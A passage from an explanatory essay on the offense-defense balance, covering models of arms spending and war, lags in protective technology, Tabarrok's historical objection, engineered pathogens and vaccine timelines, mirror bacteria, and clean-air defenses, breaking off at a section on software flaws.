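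*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges the assumption that states are always worse off when offense gains an advantage. It models two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a very large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. As the advantage shifts toward offense, they must spend more to deter each other, until war becomes the only outcome. Beyond that point, a further shift toward offense tends to make them better off. Their welfare therefore follows a U-shape and is lowest in the middle of the range.

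The improvement has two causes. First, when attack has a large enough advantage, the size of the army matters less, so states spend less on it. Wartime spending is highest when neither attack nor defense has a built-in advantage, because extra arms then do the most to change who wins. Second, wars take fewer operations, because an early attack is more likely to settle them than to end in stalemate.

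The simplest version of the model shows why an expensive peace can be unstable. Each state has resources worth 1 per period and spends *a* of that on arms. It values the disputed issues at *γ* and the other state's territory at *μ*, and it values the next period at *δ* times the present one. The cost of war is *c*. If the other side stays peaceful and an attack would succeed with probability *p*, the payoffs in the model imply that attacking is worthwhile when:

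*p* × [*γ* − *c* + *δ*(1 + *μ*)] > *δ*(1 − *a*) + *γ*/2

The left side is the expected value of the attacker's chance of winning, and the right side is what the attacker gives up by ending the peace. If *δ* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.2, *μ* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and arms take 10 percent of resources, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 63 percent. If arms take 40 percent, the threshold falls to about 44 percent, because heavier spending on arms makes peace worth less, while the winner of a war no longer has to pay for an army.

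Bressler and colleagues find examples in the unifications of China and Japan. Japan spent more than a century divided among warlords who could not easily conquer and hold large areas. New military organization and technology then made unification possible, and the peaceful Edo period followed. In China, the Qin emperor ended the Warring States period with nine years of conquest, helped by better siege technology. They add that a voluntary federation would be better than conquest. They also note that leaders have often started wars expecting a quick victory and got years of attrition instead, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941.

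The gain from a strong offense depends on the winner having something left to rule. In the numerical example, when losses from war rise from 0.1 to 1.55, they cancel the whole benefit of victory, so an attack is not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. A weapon that devastates both sides therefore does not lead to the short war, with relatively low losses, that makes welfare rise again.

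## Why protective technology can arrive much later than destructive technology

Measures of the offense-defense balance compare what the two sides can do at a given moment. They do not show how long defenders take to get there, which is often longer than attackers take because a defense has more stages to go through. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can skip or shorten most of them:

| Stage | What defenders have to do | What a one-time attacker has to do |
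|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Notice the danger and take it seriously enough to spend money | Nothing, having chosen the danger |
| Invention | Find something that works against every likely version of the attack | Find one version that works |
| Proof of safety | Show that the countermeasure will not harm the people or systems it protects | Very little, since harm is the aim |
| Production | Make enough for everyone exposed | Make one copy, or a few |
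| Deployment | Get it to everyone and keep it working | Use the weapon once, in one place |

Sotos adds that possessing a defense is not enough, because leaders also have to make a correct and timely decision to activate it.

Suppose defenders recognize a threat two years after attackers gain the capability. They then take five years to invent a countermeasure, three to prove it safe, two to produce it and five to deploy it. The protection lag is seventeen years. Doubling the speed of invention cuts the lag only to fourteen and a half years, but recognizing the threat ten years earlier cuts it to seven. Defenders can also overlap the stages, for example by building factories before the trials end, if they accept the risk of wasting some money.

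People can recognize a dangerous capability early when it is at first too expensive or difficult for most of them to use. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The easy nukes story has hardly any buffer, since anyone who hears of the discovery can use it.

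New attacks may also arrive faster than defenders can respond. If a new one appears every year and each takes three years to counter, about three have no countermeasure at any time, even if defenders work on all of them at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risk, describes the same mismatch but says it does not prove that existing safeguards are inadequate, because they may already cover the new capability.

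### What holds defenders up

Defenders often have to cover many routes when an attacker needs only one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, while Brian, who defends it, can do 10 million. After a year, Paddy has found about one bug. Anderson's assumptions imply that Brian has found about 10,000 and has a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's, although the paper gives these figures as 100,000 and 10 percent. Even with 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, Brian would need about 69 years to find half the bugs.

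Brian's position improves if one repair removes many bugs. Anderson suggests that if half of the serious bugs were of the same kind, a new compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, might eliminate that half. Programmers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. In notes on the offense-defense balance that he describes as very loose, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) writes that defense wins in the end if defenders can plug holes, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, but that every new hole stretches their attention further if they can only watch it. Even a complete repair helps in only one field, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defense because defense would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

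A second cause of delay is that defenders may have to see an attack before they can design a response, as with a vaccine against a new virus. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that if each attack needs its own defense, the lag is longer and developers are more likely to need outside funding. General defenses avoid this wait, as with an air filter that can remove a germ nobody has identified.

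Defenders can also react faster than attackers can finish an attack. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents competed to attack and defend live computer systems. Attacks that needed several steps often failed to finish within the 15-minute limit, while defending agents often found and blocked the weak point sooner, though this sometimes disrupted the service. When a defense counted as successful only if the service kept running, there was no statistically significant difference between the success rates of defenses and initial break-ins. The short time limit probably helped the defenders, since real attackers can take weeks.

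Protection can arrive late because the things that need it were often built long before the threat appeared, and replacing them takes time. Nobody designed cities to withstand nuclear explosions, for example. If builders replace 2 percent of a country's buildings each year, a safer design takes fifty years to reach all of them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only simple and completely effective remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. This delay largely disappears where a central operator can change the whole system, as a company can with the code of its own website.

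Someone also has to pay for protection, and the people who could provide it often wouldn't suffer without it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that computer users might spend $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop somebody using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. When customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the burden of proof was on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where banks grew careless. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

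Governments can pay for protection that benefits everyone, but they also have reasons to withhold it. In Anderson's example, an American intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions CyberChef and Assemblyline as examples of security tools that governments have shared. Underfunding should be least serious where those who can provide the protection also bear the losses, or where one rich country has enough at stake to pay for everybody.

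Against these delays, defenders have the advantage that governments and large companies usually get new technology before small groups do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses this to argue that faster science can make people safer. Suppose capabilities grow at a rate *g* per year and reach small groups *T* years after large organizations. If *s* and *o* are the shares of capabilities that are protective and offensive, then:

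protective capabilities of large organizations ÷ offensive capabilities of small groups = (*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

With a twenty-year delay, the last factor is about 1.5 if capabilities grow by 2 percent a year and 2.2 if they grow by 4 percent. Faster science therefore raises the ratio even if it produces many more weapons than defenses. If AI immediately gives small groups half of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for, the factors fall to about 1.2 and 1.4, so faster growth still helps, but less.

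The model treats capabilities as interchangeable, though, and a government with many protective technologies is still vulnerable to any weapon that none of them works against. The model also counts a defense as soon as large organizations can build it, which may be long before it reaches everyone exposed.

### When research on protection helps attackers

Defenders usually have to study an attack to stop it, and what they publish can help the attacker too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out what determines which side gains more from publication. They considered only the effect on security, not the other benefits of open science.

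How much attackers gain from a published discovery depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the common argument that a rival group will soon publish the same result.

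Publishing research about a danger helps defenders if they did not already know about it and if publication gets more people working on a solution. But an effective solution also has to exist, and people have to be able to spread it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, by contrast, would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping anyone build better bunkers. Publishing research on making viruses can favor either attackers or defenders, depending on whether anyone can develop a treatment in reasonable time. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote.

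Publication can bring forward both *D*, the date when attackers get the capability, and *P*, the date when protection is in place. If attackers get the capability two years sooner and protection arrives five years sooner, the lag between them shrinks by three years, although the danger begins earlier. If no protection is possible, publication can only bring *D* forward.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research is more likely to harm security than publishing software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that people cannot easily change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can hardly stop recognizing one another by voice. Detection tools may also help attackers. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtering out the articles a detector caught left ones that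 were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that developing AI for defense may speed up offense.

### Tabarrok's historical objection

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that history does not show destructive technology often getting far ahead of protection. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war as a share of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. No later technology has pushed it far outside its range between 1400 and 1650.

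Tabarrok finds similar stability in computer security. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a lone criminal can now carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced by then. Yet viruses and ransomware do not threaten a large part of the internet economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers in line with the growth of GDP and of the internet's share of it. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen a millionfold, without any noticeable change in biological attacks.

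Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that makes attack easier may not shift power much.

In a second essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), he compares fears about new weapons to predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. Those forecasters projected rising prices but ignored the substitutes and new supplies that high prices would bring. Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any defense that cost less than losing its carriers. The value at risk therefore caps what the new weapon costs defenders, and defenders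 with more to lose can afford more kinds of defense.

#### How well the evidence holds up

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense. Ben Stewart, one of the readers who replied to Tabarrok's first essay, pointed out that castles favored defense until cannon defeated them, and that machine guns and barbed wire did the same until tanks arrived. The First World War, the standard example of a war in which defense had the advantage, was also one of the deadliest. Deaths may depend mostly on how many losses a country will bear before it gives up. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that changes in military technology have had the reverse of the effect on war that scholars usually expect. War deaths could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed greatly.

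The internet figures have a similar weakness. People put valuable things online because they can mostly protect them. If they could not, the internet economy would be smaller, but the share of it at risk might be about the same.

Averages over six centuries also hide short disasters. Tabarrok's graph has a logarithmic scale and moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, 15 percent of the population, is 15,000 per 100,000. One year at that level would have raised the average for the whole period by only about 25 per 100,000, well within the normal range. One reply to Tabarrok said that wars killing more than 20 people per 100,000 seem to have become steadily more common since 1600. Another reader suggested that this may be because later wars involved more of the world at once, rather than because weapons became more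 destructive. The English Civil War killed around 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the global figure.

Even a brief period of offensive advantage may be enough to devastate the losing side. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. A later return to the normal balance between offense and defense would not have helped those who died.

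Tabarrok's comparison with oil is convincing when losses come one at a time. A navy that loses one carrier can spend money to protect the others, but a civilization that loses most of its people in one attack may have nobody left to respond. Defenders can invest before the first loss if they see it coming, which again makes early recognition valuable. Even then, they need an affordable defense, which the argument assumes exists, and they have to buy it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on companies that lag behind in cybersecurity, points out that an attacker who spends anything beats a defender who spends nothing.

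The explanation that attackers are also defenders does not cover the apocalyptic residual. Another reader, Wei Dai, observed that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon has nothing to defend. David Manheim went further and argued that if this explanation of the past is correct, there is more reason to worry about bioweapons, where an attacker need not also be a defender.

The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that a full-scale nuclear war could never appear in Tabarrok's data, because nobody would be left to collect it. He added that nuclear powers could probably build far more destructive bombs than any they have deployed, but have not done so because sane governments have no use for them. That restraint is weak evidence, since perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to choose. The genome example is also weak, because if a biological attack falls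 from a thousand times too expensive for a terrorist to a hundred times too expensive, the number of attacks remains zero. Tabarrok himself allows that thresholds at which such attacks become affordable may lie ahead.

His evidence is still a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume attackers will improve and defenders won't. It also suggests that an ordinary new weapon is less likely to upset relations between states for long. It is much less relevant to a weapon that someone with nothing to lose needs to use only once.

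### Telling a long lag from an impossible defense

How much a long wait reveals about whether protection is late or impossible depends on how long success should take. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to expand a risky technology, includes a rate at which people learn to make a dangerous technology safe. If that rate is a constant *λ* and *p* is the initial probability that protection is impossible, the probability after *t* years of failure is:

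*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*^(−*λt*)]

Suppose a defense is initially as likely to be possible as impossible. If a possible defense would take thirty years on average to develop, thirty years of failure raise the probability that no defense is possible from 50 to 73 percent. If it would take two hundred years on average, the same thirty years raise that probability only to 54 percent.

Identifying which stage is delaying protection helps show whether protection is only late or destruction will keep the advantage. If a countermeasure already works in trials but can't yet be made or distributed in sufficient quantity, protection is possible and the remaining question is whether it can become affordable. If nobody has shown that any countermeasure could work even under ideal conditions, protection may still arrive or destruction may keep the advantage. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking whether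 a fairly superficial change could remove the weakness or whether the weakness lies in the fundamentals of the system. They also ask whether defenders can detect the attack, whether detecting it is enough to stop it, and whether it is so powerful that it would overwhelm any defense.

Trends can also help distinguish a long lag from a permanent vulnerability. A long lag is more likely if each new attack takes less time to counter than the last, or if a single defense starts to work against several attacks. A permanent vulnerability is more likely if the cost of defense levels off far above what people can pay, though a different approach might still be cheaper.

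Experts who believe a defense is impossible may be wrong. Before the 1970s, many people assumed that two strangers could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but cryptographers then found a way. Even if every known design fails, an unknown one might work, so only an argument from first principles could rule out protection.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes a "tech tree", a map of possible technologies that would identify dangerous ones in advance. If the map also included protective technologies and the inventions they depend on, it could help distinguish defenses that require some earlier discovery from those that nothing known leads to. It could not show inventions whose principles nobody has yet discovered, and attackers could use it too.

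## Engineered pathogens and the slowness of medical protection

Engineered pathogens are the leading candidate for a vulnerability with a long protection lag. A pathogen copies itself and spreads from person to person, so an attacker needs to make very little of it. Vaccines, with minor exceptions, don't spread by themselves. Defenders have to design a vaccine, test it on thousands of volunteers, manufacture billions of doses and find people to administer them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that attackers have the advantage in biology because cures take longer to develop than threats and the pathogen keeps multiplying in the meantime.

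They also point out that the Black Death killed roughly half of Europe without any engineering. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 percent of humanity. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world population, which is now more than 1.2 billion people. A disease that killed half of those it infected would have to infect 30 percent of the world population to cross it. Defenders can therefore prevent civilizational devastation even if they fail to stop many infections, as long as they slow the spread enough.

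### COVID-19, HIV and the 100-day target

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received it on March 16. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to have completed a large trial, on December 2, which was 326 days after the genome appeared. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. By late 2021, half the world's people had received at least one dose of some COVID-19 vaccine. In low-income countries, only about a quarter of people had received a dose by the end of 2022.

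HIV shows how much longer the wait can be. Doctors described AIDS in 1981, and scientists identified the virus in 1983. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no licensed vaccine, and some 44 million people have died. In the most encouraging trial, in Thailand, researchers reported in 2009 that a vaccine had cut infections by 31 percent. Several later trials of other vaccines failed. A vaccine is hard to develop because HIV mutates quickly and inserts its genes into cells of the immune system. Hardly anyone's body clears it, so researchers have almost no examples of successful immunity to copy.

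Drugs against HIV have done much better. Combinations introduced in 1996 keep infected people alive, and daily pills that prevent infection followed in 2012. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 women who received twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir caught the virus. The United States approved the injections for prevention in 2025. Good protection can arrive without a vaccine, but for HIV it took decades, and many people at risk still can't get it.

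After COVID-19, governments and drug companies set a target called the 100 Days Mission. Within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, they aim to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments and a vaccine. The vaccine counts as ready once a regulator has authorized it for emergency use and factories are ready to produce it at scale, so the 100 days do not include the time needed to vaccinate people.

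The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous year's assessment. Research funding for COVID-19 fell by 18 percent in the 2024 financial year, to $1.5 billion, and funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29 percent. H5N1 bird flu was spreading through American poultry and dairy cattle but received only $50 million, about what the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS were getting before COVID-19.

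Spending on technologies that developers can adapt to many diseases rose by 21 percent in 2024. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement, though countries still had to negotiate an annex on sharing pathogen samples. But in August 2025 the US agency that funds medical countermeasures ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

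### What can happen in 100 days

Suppose that officials identify an outbreak when 100 people have caught the disease, and that the total then doubles at a steady rate:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Total infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | 105 million |
| 7 days | 14.3 | 2 million |
| 10 days | 10 | 102,400 |
| 20 days | 5 | 3,200 |

If cases doubled every five days, a vaccine that met the 100-day target would be ready for production when about 1 percent of humanity had caught the disease. At the same rate, everyone else would catch it within about another month. A real epidemic would slow before then, as people stayed at home, recovered or died, but few vaccination campaigns could keep up with spread anywhere near that fast. In March 2020, reported COVID-19 cases in several countries doubled about every three days.

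Slowing the spread helps far more than the same proportional improvement in vaccine development. Lengthening the doubling time from five days to ten reduces infections on day 100 by a factor of about a thousand, to about 102,400. If the outbreak still doubled every five days but defenders cut the time to a vaccine from 100 days to 50, the same number of people would have been infected when the vaccine was ready. But people would still have to make and deliver it. Over the following month, total infections would rise to about 800,000 with a ten-day doubling time and 6.5 million with a five-day doubling time.

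Earlier detection also buys time. With a five-day doubling time, noticing the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 6,400 gives defenders 30 more days.

### Biology or spending

Money greatly sped up the COVID-19 vaccines. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing could start during the trials. Large trials also gave an answer sooner, because with more volunteers it took less time for enough infections to occur. The delay in poor countries had much more to do with money, export restrictions and health services than with biology, since the vaccines already existed.

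Biology still limited how quickly COVID-19 vaccines could be tested, however, because people need weeks to develop immunity and the trials had to wait for volunteers to encounter the virus in ordinary life. Researchers were also lucky that years of work on SARS and MERS had already shown which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should target, so much of the research was finished before the pandemic began. They had no such head start with HIV, which still has no effective vaccine after well over $10 billion of research.

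The record of the 100 Days Mission fits both explanations. Mona Nemer, who chairs the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, wrote that her greatest concern was "the widening gap between what science can do" and what politics and finance allow. Companies dropped several drug candidates because outbreaks had faded or their business plans had changed, and more reliable funding might have kept those candidates in development. But for many virus families, early research has not led to anything ready for human trials. That could be because nobody paid for the next step or because the early ideas were poor. One way to find out would be to fund research on a few neglected families generously for a decade and see whether candidates start to advance.

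For known families of viruses, much of the lag probably depends on spending, since researchers can prepare prototype vaccines in advance and governments can keep factories ready. An engineered pathogen might not resemble anything researchers have prepared for. Its makers could also choose a disease that is hard to vaccinate against, so the quick development of COVID-19 vaccines is a poor guide to the worst case. The wait for a vaccine can last decades even when money is available, as it has for HIV.

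AI may speed up some of the work on vaccines and drugs. According to the secretariat's report, language models help design vaccines and find new uses for old drugs, but similar tools could also make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Even a vaccine designed perfectly on the first day of an outbreak would still need trials, production and delivery, which took most of the time with COVID-19.

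### Mirror bacteria

The most extreme candidate is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that they could not rule out lethal infections from mirror bacteria in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had started out skeptical of the danger.

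Mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognizes invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells normally inspect, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, lungs and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that entered the same way might survive and multiply.

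Timothy Hand, an immunologist who joined the warning, was at first unconcerned because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He told Ornes (2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*) that he changed his mind after looking at the cells that first detect an invader and start the process that leads to antibodies. Those cells also rely on receptors with a particular handedness.

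Natural predators might fail to control mirror bacteria for similar reasons. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation by members of the same group, predicts that mirror bacteria would reproduce somewhat more slowly than ordinary ones, because they could use less of the available food, but would also die much more slowly. Their numbers could therefore grow in many environments, and people, animals and crops would be exposed to them repeatedly.

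Some existing antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria, and researchers might develop more. But Adamala and colleagues think it very unlikely that antibiotics, resistant crops or specially made viruses could stop the spread, because nobody could apply them throughout the world's soils, waters and wildlife. Good treatments might take a long time to reach every human patient, while ecosystems seem more likely to remain vulnerable permanently.

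They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also said that funders should refuse to support work aimed at creating them, and that governments should consider controls on a few of the technologies that would make it possible. They did not ask for new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. They suggested studying immune responses and ways of detecting mirror bacteria, neither of which requires making one.

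#### The doubts

Some scientists think the warning is premature. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The biotechnologist Andy Ellington ranked them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants research on the risk to continue. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), said that nobody knows whether such organisms could survive or compete outside tightly controlled conditions.

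The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria expect that making one will take 10 to 30 years, so they largely agree with Zhu that it is not yet possible. If they are right about the danger, that delay gives people time to prevent it.

The biological objections are more important. Critics note that certain carbohydrates already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including in pathogens, and that immune systems can recognize both. This weakens any claim that mirror bacteria would be invisible to the immune system, although recognizing one kind of molecule may not be enough to clear an infection. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a 2026 modeling study that concluded mirror microbes would struggle to find food in the wild because they could not digest most natural nutrients. Adamala and colleagues had argued that some nutrients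 have no handedness and are common enough in nature, including inside potential hosts, to feed ordinary kinds of bacteria. The two sides therefore disagree about whether these nutrients could sustain growth against competitors, and experiments with ordinary bacteria could help settle this.

Researchers cannot safely test a whole mirror organism, because making one would create the danger. The evidence will have to come from mirror molecules, ordinary bacteria and models, so some doubt will remain. This doubt justifies caution more than it does for most speculative risks, because the expected benefits are small. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

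#### What has happened since

The warning has been unusually influential for one about a hypothetical organism. Its authors took part in meetings about mirror life during 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026, Ornes reports, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General warned that recent advances with mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to produce, and that more people might then be able to attempt it.

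*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Scientists who accept the danger still disagree about which parts of a mirror cell researchers should be free to make, since some could help produce medicines. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, which might help people notice a release sooner but would not stop the spread.

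In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude that prevention must come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defense may be impossible afterward. They advise the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is. They treat countermeasures as a limited backup.

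### Protection that works against any germ

One reason to think defense could win in biology is that protection need not be medical. London began building its sewer system in 1859, about 25 years before Robert Koch showed which bacterium causes cholera. The city's last major cholera epidemic came in 1866, mostly in an eastern district that the new system did not yet serve. Engineers had protected Londoners from a germ they could not identify, without a vaccine or a cure.

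Cleaner indoor air might protect people from airborne diseases. Filters trap particles whatever germ they carry, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of bacteria and viruses in general. Both should also work on airborne mirror bacteria, because neither depends on the handedness of molecules, though people could still meet the bacteria in soil, water and food. If the equipment is already in place when an outbreak starts, there is no lag in protection.

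#### What the tests have found

There is strong physical evidence that ultraviolet light and filters can reduce airborne pathogens. In an experiment at a Lima hospital, reported in 2009, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. When ultraviolet lamps shone near the ward's ceiling, 9.5 percent of the animals caught tuberculosis, compared with 35 percent without the lamps. In a COVID-19 ward in Cambridge, England, researchers found the virus in the air on all five days before they turned on an air filter and on none of the five days while it ran. Far-UVC, a newer kind of ultraviolet light, hardly penetrates skin or eyes, so it can be used while people are in the room. In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues used it to cut live airborne bacteria by 98 percent, even though they kept adding more.

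Trials in everyday life have given weaker results. In a trial published in 2025, germicidal lamps in the common areas of Australian care homes did not significantly reduce the rate of respiratory infections. Residents also spend time in bedrooms and close to their carers, where the lamps gave them little protection. The same problem would arise in a pandemic. If 60 percent of infections happen in shared buildings and clean air prevents 80 percent of those, total infections fall by only 48 percent.

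Masks work only if people wear them. The filter in an N95 respirator must catch at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to trap, but the wearer gets that protection only if the respirator fits tightly. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and encouraged villagers to wear them. The share of people who wore one properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. Most of the masks were cloth or surgical, and more than half of the villagers still did not wear one properly, so the trial is weak evidence of what good respirators could do if people were frightened enough to keep them on.

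Several partial defenses can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. The outbreak shrinks if defenders prevent more than two-thirds of transmission. If clean air prevents half of it and masks prevent half of the rest, each person infects only 0.75 others, and the outbreak dies out. With a disease as contagious as measles, where one person may infect 15 others, each person would still infect 3.75 others, so the same measures would slow the outbreak but not stop it.

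Sequencing could show when people need to put on the masks. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, or in swabs from travelers, and look for anything new that is becoming more common. This can find a germ that nobody has described. But while few people have a new virus, it makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so finding it early takes a great deal of sequencing. This monitoring is much more valuable against a germ that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms, because hospitals would not notice it during that time.

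#### Cost and deployment

None of this equipment is very expensive. Disposable N95 respirators cost around a dollar. Reusable rubber ones cost a few tens of dollars and can last for years with occasional new filters. At $40 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion, and that many workers could keep food, water and electricity going while everyone else stayed at home. Portable air filters cost a few hundred dollars. Putting a $300 one in each of ten million classrooms and waiting rooms would cost $3 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. Far-UVC lamps cost more, and their makers still have to deal with the ozone the lamps produce and gather more evidence on long-term exposure.

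Few places have adopted any of this on the necessary scale. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised building managers to aim for at least five changes of clean air an hour, and the American society of heating and ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols. Neither is binding unless a government or building owner adopts it. Most sewage monitoring still looks for known diseases, and untargeted sequencing is done on a much smaller scale. Building owners would pay for cleaner air, but most of the benefit would go to other people. Employers and schools might gain enough from fewer colds and flu to pay for part of it.

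### How far the balance favors attackers

*Superintelligence Strategy* supports its case by noting that many viruses have no cure, but this leaves out other ways of stopping a disease. Measles has no cure, yet vaccination has eliminated it from many countries. The argument is strongest for a new, fast-spreading pathogen that reaches people whose only protection is medical, and the COVID-19 record supports it in that situation.

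Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view of the present in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The blog The Course Correct quotes his statement that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" and his view that better technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. The blog criticizes broad faith in defensive technology but considers some of it very promising in biology if people take care over scale and institutions.

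Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are less certain about the threat in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems can now provide expert-level help with some laboratory problems, but novices may still be unable to obtain equipment and materials or carry out complex procedures. These obstacles affect when dangerous capabilities will reach more people, not how well anyone could protect against them. Bengio and colleagues judge that reducing indoor transmission, developing drugs that work against many viruses and improving laboratory safety could probably reduce biological risks at least partly.

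The evidence supports that cautious wording better than a general claim that biology favors attackers. Respirators, filters and lamps work well enough to slow many airborne diseases, and the remaining delay is mostly in paying for and installing them. They do much less inside households, and nothing against diseases that spread the way HIV does. No one has shown that these measures alone could hold back a disease as contagious as measles across a whole city.

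## Software flaws and encryption, where defense may win in the end

In software, defense has a good chance of eventually catching up with attack, because a company can write one repair and copy it to a billion devices at almost no cost. A vaccine maker, by contrast, has to produce another dose for every person it protects. Attackers may gain for years while defenders search old code and persuade people to update it, then lose their advantage as usable flaws become scarce.

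### How the flaws could run out

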